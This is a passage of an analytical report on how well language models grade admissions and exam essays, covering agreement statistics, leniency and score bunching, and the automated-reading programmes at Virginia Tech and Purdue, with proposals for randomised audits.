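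The researchers also checked whether the model scored some groups differently. Its scores correlated about equally well with the assistants' ratings for women (0.74) and men (0.73). A minority of the correlations differed significantly between the other groups they compared, and about half of those differences favoured the disadvantaged group. Average scores typically differed between groups by only 0.05 or 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 for standardised test scores. Women scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on prosocial purpose, but the human raters had also found it more often in women's essays.

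The researchers then scored the other 306,463 essays and looked up who had earned a bachelor's degree within six years of starting college. About 78% had. The degree could come from any four-year college, so the researchers could see outcomes even for applicants whom a particular college had rejected, which a single programme's records would not show.

The scores predicted graduation only weakly. Together, all seven scores from the officer-trained versions had an AUC of 0.576, where 0.5 is chance. After adjustment for test scores, activities and background, an assistant-trained leadership score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6.5% higher odds of graduating. For a student with an average chance of graduating, that is an increase of about one percentage point, compared with about six points for the same difference in test scores.

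On the 3,131 hand-rated essays, the model's scores predicted graduation slightly better than the officers' ratings used to train it (AUC 0.603 against 0.587), though the difference could be due to chance. The model may have had a small advantage because its scores can take any value between 0 and 1, while the officers could only tick a box or leave it empty.

### Trained and prompted graders

A fine-tuned model learns the raters' standards from examples, including how often they find each quality. For each quality, the average score from Lira and colleagues' model was within three percentage points of the share of essays in which the raters had found it. In Ghana, GPT-4 was given only a prompt, and it graded answers 0.7 points higher than the evaluators did. But fine-tuning requires many rated essays, probably new ones whenever a programme changes its questions, and the model also learns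 the raters' faults.

The fine-tuned RoBERTa can also make strange mistakes. For example, it gave a very high score for prosocial purpose to a sentence about donating heroin to a children's shelter. A recent chatbot would probably not make this mistake.

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on trial exams in Estonia. The trained grader was a set of regressions that predicted examiners' scores from features such as missing commas and rare words. It matched or outperformed the prompted models in the five language categories, especially on punctuation and spelling. However, the comparison favoured the trained grader because it could predict decimals while the prompted models could give only whole numbers, and because the researchers chose its settings using the same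 essays on which they reported its accuracy. They also didn't use it to grade content and argument, which matter most in an application essay.

Adding a few scored examples to the prompt takes little work. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) tested this with two example essays in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*. Agreement with human raters sometimes improved modestly, but not for every model or set of essays.

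### Why published agreement ranges from 0.00 to 0.97

Li and colleagues' research synthesis covers 65 studies of language models as essay graders, from January 2022 to August 2025. Few of them resemble selection, since 55 used language-learning tasks and seven tested subject knowledge. One that does, *Comparing machine-graded (ChatGPT) and human-graded essay scores in veterinary admissions* (Vanderstichel and Stryhn, 2024), compares ChatGPT's scores with human scores for veterinary school admissions essays. Vanderstichel and Stryhn presented it at a conference in Sydney, and it became a journal article in 2025. A school can use a comparison like this to see how much its scores would change if ChatGPT did the grading, but it would have to follow the students to find out whether it would admit better vets.

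Li and colleagues recorded quadratic weighted kappa for 38 studies, with values from 0.00 to 0.97. Most are above 0.30, but many are below 0.70, a common standard for automated scoring. They did not calculate an average because the studies were too different. In one study alone, kappa ranged from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, the prompt and the essays.

They suggest several reasons for this spread. The studies differ in language, age group, task, model ability and the quality of the human scores. Some researchers also report every result, while others publish only the best one. For example, suppose someone tries 20 equally good prompts on a small set of essays, and each kappa has a standard error of 0.08. If the errors are independent, the highest kappa will be about 0.15 above its true value.

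Li and colleagues also noticed that agreement tended to be higher with newer models, detailed rubrics and well-known public essay collections. They warn that these are only impressions from comparing different studies. The 2026 studies contradict all three patterns to some extent.

### Agreement in the 2026 studies

Mathew and colleagues had six GPT and Llama models grade 5,269 essays by school pupils and by university students learning English. On the two sets of school essays, from a well-known public collection, two human raters had a kappa of 0.72 with each other, while no model got above 0.30 with either rater. On the university essays, the highest kappa for any model was 0.34. Newer models weren't consistently better. Llama 4 had a higher kappa than Llama 3 on the university essays (0.34 versus 0.19) but a lower one on one set of school essays (0.15 versus 0.30).

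These low values make the models look worse at ordering essays than they were. Kappa can also be written as

κ = 2 · r · s₁ · s₂ ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

where r is the correlation between the two graders, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of their scores, and m₁ and m₂ are their averages. A grader who is stricter than the other, or who uses less of the scale, gets a lower kappa even if both put the essays in the same order. When Llama 3 had a kappa of 0.30, its correlation with the same rater was 0.57. A programme could correct much of this gap by moving its cut-off.

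The right correction may not carry over to the next set of essays, though. Karjus and colleagues had language models grade 781 ninth-grade and 764 twelfth-grade essays on nine categories worth up to three points each. Two examiners had also graded each essay. Gemini 2.0 Flash was 1.1 points stricter than the examiners on the ninth-grade essays but 1.7 points more lenient on the twelfth-grade essays, although the two rubrics were very similar. GPT-4.1 was too lenient on both, by 1.7 and 4.7 points. Telling it to be stricter with the older students reduced the twelfth-grade gap only to 4.3 points.

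The most careful test of whether results carry over is Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*. They collected 761 psychology assignments from three British universities and had three leading models of early 2026 mark them. To avoid the best-of-many problem, they chose each model's prompt from 27 candidates using a fifth of the assignments, then measured kappa on the rest:

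| University (assignments tested) | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge (106) | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Nottingham (138) | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Manchester Metropolitan (364) | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest kappa at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two universities. Some of the differences between models may be due to chance, but the gap between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan is too large to be explained that way. Only about an eighth of the difference in average error between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan came from their different mixes of strong and weak work. The rest could be due to the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking.

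The effect of the prompt depended on the model. Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 marks out of 100 with its best prompt to 11.9 with its worst, while GPT's ranged only from 8.8 to 9.5. Giving Gemini the university's full rubric increased its average error by 1.3 marks, and the full rubric didn't help Claude or GPT. Telling the models how common each grade was helped Claude and Gemini slightly, but not GPT. The best prompt also differed between universities, but this may be due to chance because some of the prompts were chosen using as few as 27 assignments.

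A programme that wants to use a model therefore has to test it on its own applicants' essays, even if the model has done well at another university or on last year's questions.

### Higher scores for weak essays, lower scores for strong ones

Mathew and colleagues found that the models tended to score short, underdeveloped essays higher than human raters did, and longer essays with minor language errors lower. The researchers read some of the essays where model and human scores differed most. The models often gave short essays credit for addressing the question, even when the argument was thin. They also penalised spelling mistakes in well-developed essays that human raters had given top scores. Some of these apparent mistakes may not have been the writers' own, because the school essays contain placeholders such as "@PERSON1" instead of names.

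The human raters' scores rose with length, and they may have been rewarding length itself, so it isn't clear that they were right. But if the models score application essays as they scored these, they could favour applicants who briefly meet every criterion over those who have more to say but weaker English.

Other researchers have also found that models are more generous than human markers with weak university work and harsher with strong work. In Corsi and colleagues' study, the models gave about 12 marks too many to assignments that humans had marked below 50, and about 12 too few to those marked 70 or more. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, report that two versions of ChatGPT inflated low marks and reduced high ones on 50 bioscience essays. Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Grading the Graders*, had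 eight instructors and two versions of ChatGPT grade 186 psychology essays, and found that ChatGPT was more lenient with weak essays and harsher with strong ones.

Some of this would happen with a second human marker too. Essays with very high marks include some that were lucky with their marker, so a second marker will usually give them less. If we plot the second grader's marks against the first's, the slope of the line is

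slope = r × (second grader's standard deviation ÷ first grader's standard deviation)

If two people's marks correlate at 0.7 and are equally spread out, the regression slope is 0.7, so when one person marks two essays 10 marks apart, the other marks them 7 apart on average. In Corsi and colleagues' study, the models marked essays that humans had marked 10 apart only 2.5 or 3 apart on average. So the models did bunch their marks together, with standard deviations 46% to 83% of the human ones.

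Bunching can matter a lot to a programme with a fixed cut-off, but not to one that invites the top 50 applicants, because it doesn't change the order of the essays. At Manchester Metropolitan, people gave 26% of the assignments a mark of 70 or more, and the models' combined mark for these averaged 13.8 points lower. Applying a cut-off of 70 to the models' marks would probably have excluded most of them.

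### When the human raters disagree

Corsi and colleagues cite an older study of psychology degrees in which two people marked the same work. The correlation between their marks ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 in compulsory units and was lower in optional ones. In Estonia's twelfth-grade exam, an essay gets a third reading if its two scores are more than 30% apart. According to Karjus and colleagues, this happened to 8.5% of 7,672 essays in 2024. Students appealed 96 grades that year and got 60% of them raised, though they presumably appeal when they think they have a good case.

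Noise in human scores limits how well any model can match them. Suppose two raters' scores each consist of an essay's true quality plus independent noise, and correlate at r. A model that measured true quality perfectly would then correlate with either rater at only √r. On the essays that two research assistants had rated, Lira and colleagues report average correlations of 0.69 between the assistants and 0.74 between the model and an assistant. The model agreed with the assistants better than they agreed with each other, but a perfect model would have reached about 0.83.

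Small choices in how researchers set the human benchmark can also make a model look better or worse. Karjus and colleagues compare how far a model's score is from the average of two examiners' scores with how far each examiner's score is from that average. Each examiner's score makes up half of the average. If the examiners' errors are independent, a third, equally accurate examiner would be about 1.7 (√3) times as far from the average as either of the first two, so the comparison makes the models look worse than it should.

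Their other measure is too easy to satisfy. A model's total counts as within the human range if it lies between the sum of the examiners' lower scores in each category and the sum of their higher scores. If one examiner gives a 2 in five categories and a 1 in the other four, and the second does the opposite, their totals are 14 and 13, but the "human range" runs from 9 to 18. The best models' totals fell inside this range for about two thirds of the ninth-grade essays.

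When each essay has only one human mark, it can be impossible to tell whether the human or the model is wrong when they disagree. Corsi and colleagues found that all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. They conclude that the models share a flaw, and that this is why averaging their marks didn't help much. The models certainly share the bunching, but if a human marker was too harsh on an assignment, three accurate models would all give it a higher mark, and the analysis would count that as a shared error.

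Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better prediction either. In Lira and colleagues' study, the admissions officers agreed with each other much less than the research assistants did, and the model matched the officers' ratings less closely. Yet scores from the model trained on the officers' ratings predicted graduation slightly better (an AUC of 0.576, against 0.560 for the research assistants' version). Perhaps the officers noticed things that matter in college but are hard to define in a rubric.

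### Similar averages, different applicants

*Comparing AI Tools and Human-Graded Literature Review Scores* (Elsohaby, 2025) reports scores from a veterinary research course in Hong Kong. Two human reviewers' average scores were only 1.1 points apart, but their scores correlated at just 0.21, which means they often disagreed about which students had done well.

If two graders' scores follow bell curves and each grader picks the top half of the applicants, the share of one grader's picks that the other also picks is

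shared picks = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

Picking names out of a hat would give 50%.

| Graders | Correlation | Shared picks |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers in Hong Kong | 0.21 | 57% |
| Claude and human markers, Manchester Metropolitan | 0.43 | 64% |
| GPT and human markers, Cambridge | 0.67 | 73% |
| Two human markers, compulsory psychology units | 0.47 to 0.93 | 66% to 88% |

At Cambridge, where agreement was highest, using GPT-5.4 instead of the human markers would still replace more than a quarter of the people in the top half, even if a programme first adjusted the model's marks to have the same average and spread as the human marks.

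A model can match human raters' average score but score individual essays quite differently. On ninth-grade essays in Estonia, OpenAI's o4-mini gave the same average score as the examiners, but its scores for individual essays typically differed from theirs by 2.7 points out of 27. Kay and colleagues also found broadly similar averages but large differences on individual essays.

### From matching scores to choosing people

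Knowing how closely a model matches human graders reveals surprisingly little about whether it would choose better or worse people. Let v be the correlation between the evaluators' grades and later performance, and r the correlation between the evaluators' grades and the model's. The model's own correlation with later performance can then be anywhere in the range

r · v ± √((1 − r²)(1 − v²))

If human ratings correlate with later outcomes at v = 0.3, and model scores correlate with human ratings at r = 0.9, which would be exceptionally close agreement, the correlation between model scores and outcomes could be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.69. The extremes are unlikely in practice, but a model that matches evaluators almost perfectly could still be clearly better than they are at finding good applicants, or no use at all.

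The graduation data avoid this problem because both graders can be compared against an outcome. Suppose a college admitted the half of applicants with the highest officer-trained scores, and nothing else about their education changed. An AUC of 0.576 implies that about 82% of them would graduate instead of 78%. Using the officers' own ratings instead of the model's scores would change the result by less than one percentage point.

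But this calculation used applicants whom colleges had already accepted or rejected without the model. Lira and colleagues point out that people have more reason to game a measure once it affects decisions, and that applicants might use ChatGPT to write essays that the algorithm would score highly. They recommend using such scores to support human judgement, not replace it. They didn't test that arrangement, because nobody in their study made a decision after seeing the model's scores.

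None of these studies used a cut-off to decide who advanced, so they also can't measure how a model's leniency affects selection. In Ghana, leniency accounted for most of the extra offers under AI-only grading.

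## Programmes that use automated grading without a randomised comparison

Virginia Tech and Purdue University both use a language model to grade real applications, but a person makes the final choice. At Virginia Tech someone still reads every essay, while at Purdue one coordinator processed about 1,200 applications in four hours. Neither university kept a random group of applicants under its old process, so nobody can tell whether the new process picks better students.

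### Virginia Tech: one human reader and one model

Applicants to Virginia Tech write four short essays. Two people used to score each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. In July, Virginia Tech (2025) announced that a model would replace one of the two readers, starting with the admissions round that opened that August. A second person now reads the essay only if the human's and the model's scores differ by more than two points. Admissions staff still make every admission decision.

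The university's researchers developed the model over three years. They trained it on past essays and the scoring rubric, according to Gecker's (2025) Associated Press report, *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*. Louis Hickman, who also worked on the college essay study by Lira and colleagues, leads the team.

Virginia Tech uses the model to confirm the human reader's score, according to its *FAQs* (2025). It doesn't explain whether it keeps the human score or averages the two when they are within two points. If it keeps the human score, the model's only effect is to bring in another person when the gap is larger. If it averages them, the model can change the human score by up to one point.

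Juan Espinoza, who runs enrolment at the university, told Gecker that the model saves at least 8,000 hours. A person takes about two minutes per essay, so one reading of all four essays from the previous year's 57,622 applicants takes about 7,700 hours, or a working week for each of the 200 readers. The estimate therefore seems to count the whole second reading as saved. But the stricter rule for disagreements also creates new readings:

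readings saved per essay = 1 + share that needed a third reader before − share that needs a second person now

Suppose the gaps between two scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, whether the second reader is a person or the model. With scores in whole points, about 2% of essays would have needed an extra reader under the old rule, and 21% would need one now. The saving would still be about 6,200 hours.

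Virginia Tech also expected to announce decisions in late January, a month earlier than usual. In the last round with two human readers, it planned to answer early applicants by late February (Virginia Tech, 2025). Press coverage such as Bloomberg Law's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) attributed the faster decisions to AI. However, the university also moved its early deadline from 15 November to 1 November, which could account for about half of the month saved.

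In October 2026, Virginia Tech reported that it had met its goals for the first class admitted under the new process, with 7,495 students from 58,052 applications. A university can fill its places whether it chooses well or badly, so this isn't evidence about the essay scores. The university doesn't appear to have published how often the model and the reader disagree, how often the extra reader changes the result, or whether either rate differs between groups of applicants. In the abstract of a conference session in *Admissions in the Age of AI*, Espinoza and Pacheco (2026) promise consistency and fairness but give no figures.

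Better outcome data will come later, but only for the 13% of applicants who enrolled. Virginia Tech reports each year how many students stay on, as in *Strong retention rate highlights fall enrollment census* (2025), and the first figure for the class that entered in 2026 will be available in autumn 2027. The university's records can't show whether a low essay score kept out someone who would have done very well (the selective labels problem).

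### How an independent second reader differs from advice

Virginia Tech hasn't specified whether the human reader sees the model's score before scoring the essay. If the reader doesn't, the arrangement is human-only grading with an automatic check. If the reader does, it is AI-assisted grading, and the check is much weaker.

The reason is that advice shrinks the gap that is supposed to trigger another reading. If a reader moves a fraction w of the way towards the model's score, then

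remaining gap = (1 − w) × original gap

so the two-point rule catches only original gaps larger than 2 ÷ (1 − w). Evaluators in Ghana had a w of about 0.23, which would raise the effective threshold to 2.6 points. A reader who went halfway would raise it to 4, the same as the old rule, even though the reported disagreements would look smaller than ever.

Agreement between people and a model is hard to interpret when people start from the model's score. AACSB's *Scoring Students’ Critical Thinking at Scale* (2026) describes a business-school coursework assessment from the company Peregrine, in which lecturers at 13 institutions could change the AI's scores. They left 90–92% of the scores unchanged across 7,406 responses per criterion. The article presents this as support for the scores, but two independent scores for each response would be much better evidence.

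Even an independent second reader catches only the mistakes it doesn't share. Suppose a human reader takes four points off an essay for clumsy English, which shouldn't count under the rubric, and the model's own errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the model ignores the clumsy English, the two scores differ by more than two points about 91% of the time. If the model has learned from past readers to take off two points for it, that falls to about 50%. Two human readers can also share a prejudice, but a model trained on their scores is especially likely to pick it up.

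A model that bunches its scores towards the middle, as several did in the marking studies, would miss other errors. If a reader gives a 7 to an essay that deserves an 11, and the model gives it a 9, nobody looks at it again. The model would also send many essays with very high or very low human scores for another reading, including ones that the reader scored correctly.

Replacing a human reader also removes one person's judgement of the essay. If two readers are equally accurate and make independent errors, averaging their scores reduces the typical error by about 29%. If Virginia Tech used to average the two scores and now uses the single human score, it loses this benefit on most essays but gains a closer check on large errors. Whether the scores are better or worse overall depends on how accurate the model is.

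### Purdue: a model in place of the human graders

Purdue's Summer Undergraduate Research Fellowship (SURF) places students in research projects with faculty mentors. Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review*, describe how the programme chose candidates for summer 2026. In earlier years it recruited and trained a team of people to grade the applicants' statements of purpose. This time GPT-5.2 did the grading:

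1. Staff applied eligibility rules, such as a minimum grade average and a statement of at least 450 words, which cut about 3,000 applications to 1,200.
2. The model scored each statement from 0 to 3 on six qualities, including initiative, problem solving and fit with the applicant's career plans. For each score, it wrote a rationale with good and bad points and quoted from the statement.
3. The programme coordinator went through the results in order of total score and marked the strongest applicants in the selection system.
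4. The programme made its final selection using other criteria as well.

The model took 4.6 hours and cost $25, or about two cents per applicant. The coordinator spent about four hours. Aggarwal and colleagues contrast this with the several weeks it took to organise human graders. Their comparison sets working hours against calendar time and leaves out the work of developing the prompt and rubric, but the saving is probably still large.

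They also stress that the model didn't shortlist anyone and that human judgement remained central. But four hours for 1,200 applicants is 12 seconds each, and the statements were 500 to 2,000 words long. At two minutes per statement, the time Virginia Tech's readers spend on one short essay, the coordinator could have read only 120. The quotations were meant to let the coordinator confirm a score without rereading the whole statement.

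The coordinator therefore had real influence over decisions about applicants near the top of the list. Under the old process, a person would also have read the statements of those near the bottom, but now the model's score probably decided their outcome, which is close to AI-only grading.

Quotations help the coordinator catch scores that the evidence doesn't support, but not evidence that the model missed. If the model gives a 3 for initiative and quotes a sentence about a compulsory course, the coordinator can see that the score is too high. If it gives a 1 because it overlooked a paragraph about an independent project, its quotations won't include that paragraph. The coordinator would have to read the statement to notice the error, and is least likely to do so for applicants with low totals.

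#### How the programme checked the model

The coordinator scored about three strong, three average and three weak statements as examples for the model. The team then adjusted the prompt until the model's scores matched the coordinator's on these statements. This is a sensible way to develop a prompt, but it is a weak test because the team tuned the prompt to the same statements. Even nine matches on new statements would be compatible with a mismatch rate of up to 28%.

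Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they compared the model with people only informally and calculated no kappa. They plan a proper comparison with a panel of human reviewers.

The researchers compared three models on all 1,200 statements. When GPT-5.2 gave an applicant at least 13 points out of 18, the highest and lowest of the three models' totals differed by an average of about 2 points or less. When it gave fewer than 10, they differed by an average of 4 or more. The researchers suggest that weak statements are more ambiguous, so models interpret them differently.

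Differences in leniency could explain much of the pattern. GPT-4o tended to give weak statements higher scores than GPT-5.2 did, which widens the gap even if both models rank the applicants the same way. The team had found the third model, GPT-5-mini, inadequate for the task, so its scores may have widened the gap further. Correlations between the models' totals would help separate differences in leniency from disagreement about which applicants are better.

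If the disagreement is real, it matters especially for this workflow, because the coordinator does the least checking on the applicants whose scores depend most on the choice of model.

The team also rewrote the rubric, replacing qualities like "contagious enthusiasm" with things a reader can point to, such as having applied for competitive opportunities. Aggarwal and colleagues found that this made the model's scores more consistent and easier to verify. But it may also have changed who does well, since an applicant can be enthusiastic without having known which opportunities to apply for. As in Ghana, a comparison with earlier years would mix the effects of the model and the new rubric.

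The programme can record which applicants it accepted and how they did over the summer. Like Virginia Tech, it has no such results for the applicants it rejected, and its extra selection criteria make it hard to attribute even the accepted applicants' results to the model.

### Keeping some applications under the old process

Universities sometimes run a trial before they adopt an AI tool. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the University of Maryland tested its AI study assistant on a random group of students before offering it to everyone. Only 15% of the students in the study used it. If a tool helps only its users, the average effect on everyone offered it is 15% as large as the effect on users, and detecting it takes about 44 times as many people as it would if everyone used the tool (1 ÷ 0.15²). Randomly assigning how staff read each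 application mostly avoids this problem, because the university decides how each one is read.

Virginia Tech could send the essays of a random 5% of applicants, about 2,900 people, to two human readers as before. The model would score these essays too, but the university would store those scores without using them. At two minutes per essay, the extra reading would take about 390 hours, or 5% of the time the model is supposed to save.

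This would show fairly precisely how the model affects essay scores and the number of extra readings. The university would also have a good chance of detecting a change of about 2.7 percentage points in the share of applicants who get an offer. But the offer rate could stay the same while different applicants get offers, so the more important outcome is how many applicants enrol and do well.

An effect on the share of applicants who enrol and return for a second year is much harder to measure. If that share is 12%, the smallest change the university could reliably detect is about 1.7 percentage points with 5% of applicants in the comparison group, and about 0.8 points with half of them in it. Essays are one part of an application, so the true effect may well be smaller than either.

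A more efficient lottery includes only the applicants who would get different decisions from the two processes. Staff would run both processes in full on a random sample of applications. If both lead to the same decision, the university follows it. If they differ, a coin toss determines which decision the university follows. Most applicants would get the same decision either way, so including them in the comparison only adds noise.

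### Sending some rejected applicants forward

Purdue could learn more from a different lottery. After the coordinator finishes, a computer would randomly pick a few applicants who were passed over and add them to the shortlist, without telling the final selectors which ones were added.

The chance of being picked can vary, as long as the programme records it and nobody's chance is zero. Each successful applicant from the lottery then stands for several others:

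estimated good applicants passed over = Σ (1 ÷ chance of being picked), summed over those picked who succeed

In this invented example, the coordinator passes over 1,000 applicants and the lottery favours those who came close:

| Applicants passed over | Number | Picked at random | Succeeded | Estimated good applicants in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the shortlist | 200 | 20 | 8 | 80 |
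| Further down | 800 | 20 | 2 | 80 |

The programme would have missed about 160 good applicants, half of them from far down the list. Applying the lottery's overall success rate of 25% (10 of 40) to everyone would give 250, which is too high because so many of the applicants picked had nearly made it. The estimate of 160 is still rough, because with 2 successes out of 20, the lower group could contain anywhere from about 20 to 240 good applicants. A programme would need to repeat the lottery for several years or pick more people to get a more precise estimate.

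The programme could use the same data to test other graders by having a newer model or people grade the old statements. Because the lottery provides outcomes for applicants with low scores as well as high ones, the programme could then estimate how well each grader would have selected applicants.

A lottery that advances some rejected applicants works best when the next stage, such as an interview, takes few resources. A university can see how an applicant does there only by admitting them, and few would admit someone they had rejected just to check an essay score. Virginia Tech could instead hold the lottery among applicants so close to the admission cutoff that staff have no strong reason to prefer one over another. This would show whether the essay scores help to choose between borderline applicants, but not whether they wrongly place others far below the cutoff. The university could also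 find out which rejected applicants graduated elsewhere, much as Lira and colleagues did.

Virginia Tech could audit its essay scores without changing any admission decision at first. It could send a random 1% of essays to another person, even when the first reader and the model agree, which would take fewer than 80 hours a year. If these extra readers often gave very different scores, the two-point rule would be missing errors. The university could also randomise whether the first reader sees the model's score. Comparing both groups' scores with the extra readers' scores would show whether seeing the model's score makes people more accurate or just makes them agree with it.
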